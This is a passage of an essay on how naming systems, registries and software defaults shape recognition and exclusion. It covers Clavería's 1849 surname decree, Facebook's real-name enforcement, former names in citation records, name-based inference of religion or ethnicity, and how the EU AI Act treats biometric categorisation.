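In *Rethinking Recognition* (2000), the political philosopher Nancy Fraser treats misrecognition as a matter of status. It occurs when institutions treat some people as less than full members of society and so prevent them from participating as equals. A law that allows only opposite-sex couples to marry does this whether or not it hurts anyone's feelings. The housing website does it too, since Wulan, the single-named patient from the earlier example, could not apply for a flat under her own name. A spellchecker's underline in a private letter would hardly prevent anyone from participating as an equal.

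Critics can use Fraser's account without evidence about essentialist beliefs, because it locates the injustice in the rule that excludes people. Liu and colleagues draw on Fraser's later work for their claim that erasure can cast people as unworthy of moral or political concern. But Fraser warns that campaigns for recognition can reify groups by pressing members to conform to one supposedly authentic culture, and can distract from how money is distributed. Changing the rule that excludes people is often a better remedy than celebrating their identity.

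Patricia Hill Collins's *Black Feminist Thought* describes "controlling images" of Black women, such as the loyal servant, the domineering matriarch and the welfare mother, which make racism, sexism and poverty seem natural. The matriarch image encourages people to blame Black mothers when their children do badly at school, which draws attention away from the schools. Blodgett and colleagues cite Collins for the idea that such images provide "ideological justification" for oppression.

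A controlling image purports to explain why a group is badly off. Résumé-ranking software that keeps putting Black names near the bottom might encourage such an image if recruiters came to blame the applicants for being out of work. A form that rejects single names suggests no obvious explanation for a group's disadvantage. To test for legitimation, researchers would therefore have to ask recruiters why they think Black applicants are more often unemployed, as well as how good they think the applicants are.

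### Surnames as instruments of rule

Naming could serve power long before computers. In *The Production of Legal Identities Proper to States* (2002), James Scott, John Tehranian and Jeremy Mathias argue that states largely created the permanent, inherited surname. Villagers could tell one John from another by his trade, his father or his farm, and might call him different things on different occasions. A tax collector from the capital needed a local guide to tell them apart, and the guide might be unwilling to help. Once John had a fixed surname, the collector could look him up in a register.

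The Spanish governor of the Philippines, Narciso Clavería, was open about the purposes of his November 1849 decree on surnames. Cruikshank (2021) reproduces its preface in *Franciscan Responses to Claveria's Decree on Apellidos*. Clavería had toured the provinces and found that Filipinos generally had no family surnames. Many used saints' names, so thousands of unrelated people shared the same name, and priests could not use parish books to prove how closely a couple were related before marriage. The decree was also meant to secure taxes and compulsory labour, and to expose unauthorised migrants and people hiding from the tax collector.

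Clavería's officials compiled a catalogue of 60,662 names, some Spanish, some indigenous, and others taken from plants, minerals, geography and the arts. Provincial governors sent all or part of it to each parish, where families without an established inherited surname had to take one. According to Scott's earlier book *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the government enforced this by forbidding officials to accept any petition or deed that used another name, much as a web form now rejects an entry that fails its validation rules.

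Ramscar and colleagues apply an entropy formula to names. By that formula, each of the catalogue's 60,662 surnames would have provided about 15.9 bits of information if Filipinos had used them all equally often, enough to narrow a million people down to about 16. In practice, many towns received only a few pages of the alphabetical list, so whole towns took surnames with the same first letter. In a town with 500 names to choose from, a surname would provide at most 9 bits. It was less useful for telling neighbours apart, but it could show which town a stranger had come from, which was useful to a governor worried about migration.

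Some of the priests who had to carry out the plan objected. Victorino del Moral, a Franciscan, had about 14,000 parishioners in the town of Majayjay and 61 outlying settlements, and many of them moved between provinces. He argued that families had a recognised right to name their children at baptism, and that the decree could provoke unrest in an area where the army had put down a religious movement nine years earlier. He also denied that shared names were the main problem. Spaniards shared saints' names too, he said, and confusion in the courts had more to do with ignorance, faulty memory and lies about what the baptismal register contained.

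These are a priest's views and may not match those of his parishioners. A joint protest by 23 Franciscans, including del Moral, dealt mostly with their own status, since they resented being treated as civil servants whom a commissioner could correct. Cruikshank found nothing to show whether the protests had any effect.

The decree still causes confusion about ancestry. According to The Philippine Star's *Ten things to know about the Catalogo* (2023), many Filipinos wrongly believe that their surname means they have a Hispanic ancestor, or that they are related to others who share it. In many cases, their ancestors chose from the same page of the Catalogo. A classifier that associates Spanish surnames with Hispanic people can likewise mistake Filipinos for Hispanic people, which probably helps explain why such tools so often misclassify them.

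### What people lost and gained

Gautam and colleagues note that governments in the United States, Canada and Australia forced Western names on Indigenous people. In 1941 the Canadian government began issuing numbered discs to Inuit, who had no inherited surnames, so that officials could keep track of them. It replaced the numbers with surnames around 1970, in a project led by an Inuk, Abe Okpik. Blodgett and colleagues cite a study of white speakers who insisted on keeping offensive place names over Indigenous people's objections.

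An 1887 US law divided tribal land into plots for individual owners. Children could inherit a plot more easily if they shared a surname with their parents, and from 1903 the government paid Charles Eastman, a Dakota doctor, to give families surnames on the land rolls. A surname thus helped a family defend its claim to land, but only within a system that took most tribal land. The 1887 law led to the loss of about 90 million acres by 1934.

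In other cases the gains were more straightforward, because a stable legal name lets someone prove their age, inherit a house, collect a pension and avoid arrest for another person's debts. Scott lists vaccination and schooling alongside taxation and conscription as things a state can do only when it can find people. Even Clavería's complaint about the parish books described a real inconvenience to couples who wanted to marry.

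How much people benefit from a register depends heavily on whether they can influence its use. Filipinos in 1849 had no say over the taxes and labour that the new names helped secure. Voters in a democracy have some say, and may reasonably accept a register that helps fund hospitals.

### Real names and former names online

Companies have since made their own rules about names. Google required people to use their usual names on its social network Google+ from 2011 to 2014 and suspended many who did not. Facebook asks people to use the name they go by in everyday life. In September 2014 it suspended the accounts of drag performers in San Francisco. Facebook executive Chris Cox said this happened after one user reported several hundred accounts as fake. Facebook also locked out Native American users, including Dana Lone Hill, whose real surname apparently looked invented.

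Facebook's reason for the rule was that people who use their own names are easier to hold responsible for fraud and harassment. The drag performers and Lone Hill were mostly complying with it. The problem was the enforcement, which let strangers challenge a name and left its owner to find documents. Facebook apologised, and in December 2015 it shifted some of the work to the accusers by requiring them to explain why they were reporting a name.

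Scholarly databases create a similar burden for authors who change their names. Many publishers now correct an author's name on published papers, but the old name remains in records held by others. Suppose a trans woman published 20 papers before she transitioned, and each has been cited 30 times. Even if her publishers correct all 20 papers, her former name is still in 600 citations and may remain in library catalogues and search indexes. Anyone who finds both names can infer that she is trans, even if she has told nobody at her current university.

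A gender label that a researcher infers can last as long as a former name. In 2012 Adam Vogel and Dan Jurafsky published a list of NLP authors with a gender for each. Saif Mohammad reused that list in 2020, in the study of NLP publications that Gautam and colleagues criticise, so any author mislabelled in 2012 would have been mislabelled again in 2020. Authors who have changed their names can search for the old ones, but few authors would think to check whether a stranger has published a gender for them.

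### Who sets the default and who pays to correct it

In each of these cases an organisation chose the default, and the people it did not fit had to correct it. This uneven burden helps explain why such defaults last. Suppose Emily and Wulan each use 50 online services. One service mishandles Emily's name, and 20 mishandle Wulan's. If each problem takes 15 minutes to sort out, Emily loses 15 minutes and Wulan loses five hours.

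If 10,000 people are in Wulan's position, they lose 50,000 hours in total. Repairing all 20 services might take 200 hours of programming each, or 4,000 hours. The repairs would save society far more time than they take, but the companies would spend the 4,000 hours and save almost none of the 50,000. A company can therefore leave the fault in place for years even if no one there has a low opinion of single names.

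This is the clearest way software can widen a gap between groups. It can happen whenever a default suits most customers and the users it fails can't pass the burden of fixing it to someone else, even if nobody involved holds essentialist beliefs. Public pressure can change a company's incentives, as the spellchecker campaign did for Microsoft, but campaigning is also a burden on those who do it.

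### The dilemma of visibility

Records that help an institution serve a minority can also help someone persecute it. *Terms of inclusion* (Hoffmann, 2020) gives several examples. US officials took special censuses of the Choctaw, Creek and Eastern Cherokee before forcing them west of the Mississippi, and used census data to intern Japanese Americans in the Second World War. Population records in Germany, Poland and the Netherlands helped the Nazis find Jews and Roma, and IBM and its subsidiaries supplied equipment that processed data for the regime. Belgian colonial registration later aided the killing of Tutsi in Rwanda.

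When a dataset doesn't record religion or ethnicity, people can use names to infer them. Gautam and colleagues warn that classifying persecuted groups by name can threaten a whole group's safety when someone uses the classification for surveillance.

Inaccuracy offers little protection. Suppose a persecuted minority makes up 1% of a country of one million people. The police have a program that recognises 90% of the minority's names, and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. If $\pi$ is the minority's share of the population, $r$ the proportion of its members that the program finds, and $f$ the proportion of other people it flags, then the share of flagged people who really belong to the minority is

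$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.99} \approx 31\%$$

The list contains 9,000 members of the minority and 19,800 other people. A company trying to be fair would find the program nearly useless, but a government willing to arrest the wrong people could use it as it is. Improving $r$ from 60% to 90% would expose another 3,000 members.

The dilemma is less severe for some improvements than for others. A spellchecker can accept "Dhruti" as a name without any information about the religion or ethnicity of people who have it. The same goes for a form that accepts single names. Developers do need lists of names sorted by group to check that the spellchecker works equally well for everyone, but they can use published lists instead of customer records. The danger is greatest when an institution assigns each named person to a group and keeps the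 result. A city could compare housing waits by ethnicity through an anonymous survey instead of adding ethnicity to its housing register, although it would then have trouble correcting individual cases.

### Inclusion and its critics

When someone shows that a system works badly for a minority, the usual remedy is to include the minority. Hoffmann thinks this often protects the companies responsible. A company that promises to be more inclusive admits the earlier harm but presents its own technology as the solution, and people stop asking whether the company should collect the data or build the system at all. Hoffmann calls this "discursive violence", meaning ways of talking that make other harms seem normal or acceptable.

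Two of Hoffmann's examples concern gender fields. In 2014 Facebook expanded its gender options from two to 56. Rena Bivens, whose research Hoffmann cites, found that Facebook's database converted the new options back into a binary without telling users, so the change was partly cosmetic. The dating app Tinder added gender options in 2016, after reports that other users were harassing transgender people and singling them out for exclusion. Hoffmann argues that this made transgender users responsible for managing their own safety and visibility, when Tinder should have been accountable to them.

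Inclusion can also require more surveillance. After researchers showed that facial recognition worked worse on darker skin, IBM released a large dataset of faces balanced by skin tone, gender and age. In another case, low-paid workers secretly photographed homeless people and students to make a dataset more diverse. Such efforts give companies good publicity, more detailed data to sell or use for advertising, and perhaps less attention from regulators.

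Hoffmann shows convincingly what companies gain from inclusion but offers little evidence that it delays deeper change. The article analyses a selection of advertisements, mission statements and design changes, and Hoffmann describes this reading as "open-ended and provocative, as opposed to definitive or complete". It does not compare places where companies adopted inclusive designs with places where they did not. One of Hoffmann's notes suggests that inclusion and deeper change can go together. After releasing its balanced dataset, IBM announced that it would stop working on facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling it to the police.

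The case for inclusion is that people have to use these systems now. If Wulan needs treatment this week, the objection that a better surname field would make the hospital look virtuous doesn't help her. Fraser's account also supports fixing the field, because the fix removes a rule that kept Wulan from being treated like other patients. The fix gives the hospital no new power over her, since it already had her name and now stores it correctly. Facebook, by contrast, used its longer menu to invite people to disclose something it could use to target advertisements. Hoffmann's criticism applies much better to changes that collect more information about people than to changes that let a system accept what they have already given.

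### Refusing to build

Some systems would do more harm if they worked better. A program that guessed everyone's religious sect correctly from their name would be more dangerous in the hands of a militia than one that was often wrong. Including more sects in its training data can't fix that, and the sensible response is not to build it. Hoffmann mentions several traditions of criticism that take this view, including refusal, abolition and outright prohibition.

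Refusal alone is unlikely to prevent surveillance, because general language models can already guess religion from names, as Dasanaike's Lebanese test showed. An official with bad intentions doesn't need a specialist tool. But the official would still have to turn a chatbot's guesses into a reliable list of a million people, and researchers who publish a tested tool with error rates for each sect do much of that work in advance. Companies can also decline to sell classification by religion, even if they can't remove the ability from a model.

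Refusing to classify people can also harm them, as when a lending audit could have protected Black borrowers. These borrowers bear both the risk of an audit and the harm of not having one, which is a good reason to let organisations that represent them help decide. Developers who don't consult them make much the same mistake whether they classify them or refuse to.

### What the EU AI Act covers

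The European Union has prohibited some kinds of classification by law. Article 5(1)(g) of its AI Act bans certain systems that sort people by their biometric data. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, the Act's first prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, set out five conditions that a case has to meet:

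- Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- It is a biometric categorisation system.
- It categorises individuals, not just a group as a whole.
- It does so on the basis of their biometric data.
- Its aim is to work out their race, politics, religion or philosophy, sexual orientation or sex life, or whether they belong to a trade union.

The EU AI Act defines biometric data as personal data that results from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. *Recital 30* gives a face and a fingerprint as examples. The guidelines do not mention names, but they exclude from the ban sorting people by social media activity, or by clothes and accessories such as scarves and crosses. A typed name, like a cross, is not a bodily characteristic, so the ban almost certainly does not cover inferences from names. This article stops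 a company from selling a program meant to identify Miaoran Li's race from his voice, but not one that guesses it from his name.

The list also omits gender, so the article does not ban software that infers gender from faces. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* emphasises that the law targets particular inferences and leaves much biometric categorisation legal.

Other rules fill part of the gap. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an inference about someone's religion or ethnicity may count as sensitive data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which generally prohibits processing such data without an exception such as explicit consent. A shop that guessed its customers' religion from their names would probably need such an exception. The AI Act also bans using profiling alone to predict whether a person will commit a crime, which would presumably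 apply to police who made such predictions from names. The ban does not cover administrative offences, such as minor irregularities in tax returns.

Name-based inference could also form part of a system that the Act classes as "high-risk", such as software that screens job applicants. High-risk systems face extra obligations, but a 2026 package of amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for those listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

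EU lawmakers have addressed the dilemma of visibility by considering the purpose of the processing. The ban on biometric categorisation exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets, and the guidelines give the example of preventing an algorithm from reducing an ethnic group's chances of a job interview. Orrick reports that the amendments also widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) notes that developers may use sensitive data for this only where "strictly necessary".

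Such limits are useful where courts and regulators enforce them, but a register compiled for a permitted purpose still exists if a later government changes the law. Gautam and colleagues also point out that the Act does nothing about authoritarian regimes that use the same technology.

### Does software only mirror inequality?

A sceptic could accept all this history and still deny that today's software adds much to the harm. Prejudice about names is older than computers, and the résumé experiments found it in human employers. In *Renouncing Personal Names* (2009), Mahmood Arai and Peter Skogman Thoursie compared immigrants in Sweden who changed their surnames to Swedish-sounding or neutral ones with similar immigrants who kept theirs. The two groups' earnings had moved together before the change, but afterwards the earnings of those with new names rose. The cause was presumably how employers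 reacted to names, which a better spellchecker would not have changed. On this view, software reflects existing prejudice, and critics who want to reduce inequality should focus on employers, landlords and schools.

Form fields, pronoun errors and inferred labels probably don't explain much of the large inequalities in income and status, and nobody has shown that they do. Software that stores names exactly as typed might even reduce some gaps, because it treats everyone alike, while a clerk who dislikes foreign names can misspell them on purpose.

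But unlike a mirror, software often doesn't change when society does. A database can keep displaying a scholar's former name after her colleagues, her employer and the government have adopted the new one. The spellchecker rejected 41% of babies' names one year and far fewer after an update, although British attitudes to those names can't have changed by nearly as much. In these cases the software's designers, rather than society at large, determined who had a problem. The resulting burdens are real but mostly small, and it takes further argument to show that they amount to a hierarchy.

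Fraser's account covers rules that shut people out of something important, such as housing or a bank account. Weaker effects need to be measured, and Microsoft's update, which stopped its software from underlining names like Dhruti, offers a chance to do so. Large organisations often install new versions at different times, so researchers could survey staff before and after each installation. If staff who had the update became less likely to see those names as foreign than staff still waiting for it, that would suggest the underline had influenced their opinions as well as reflecting them.
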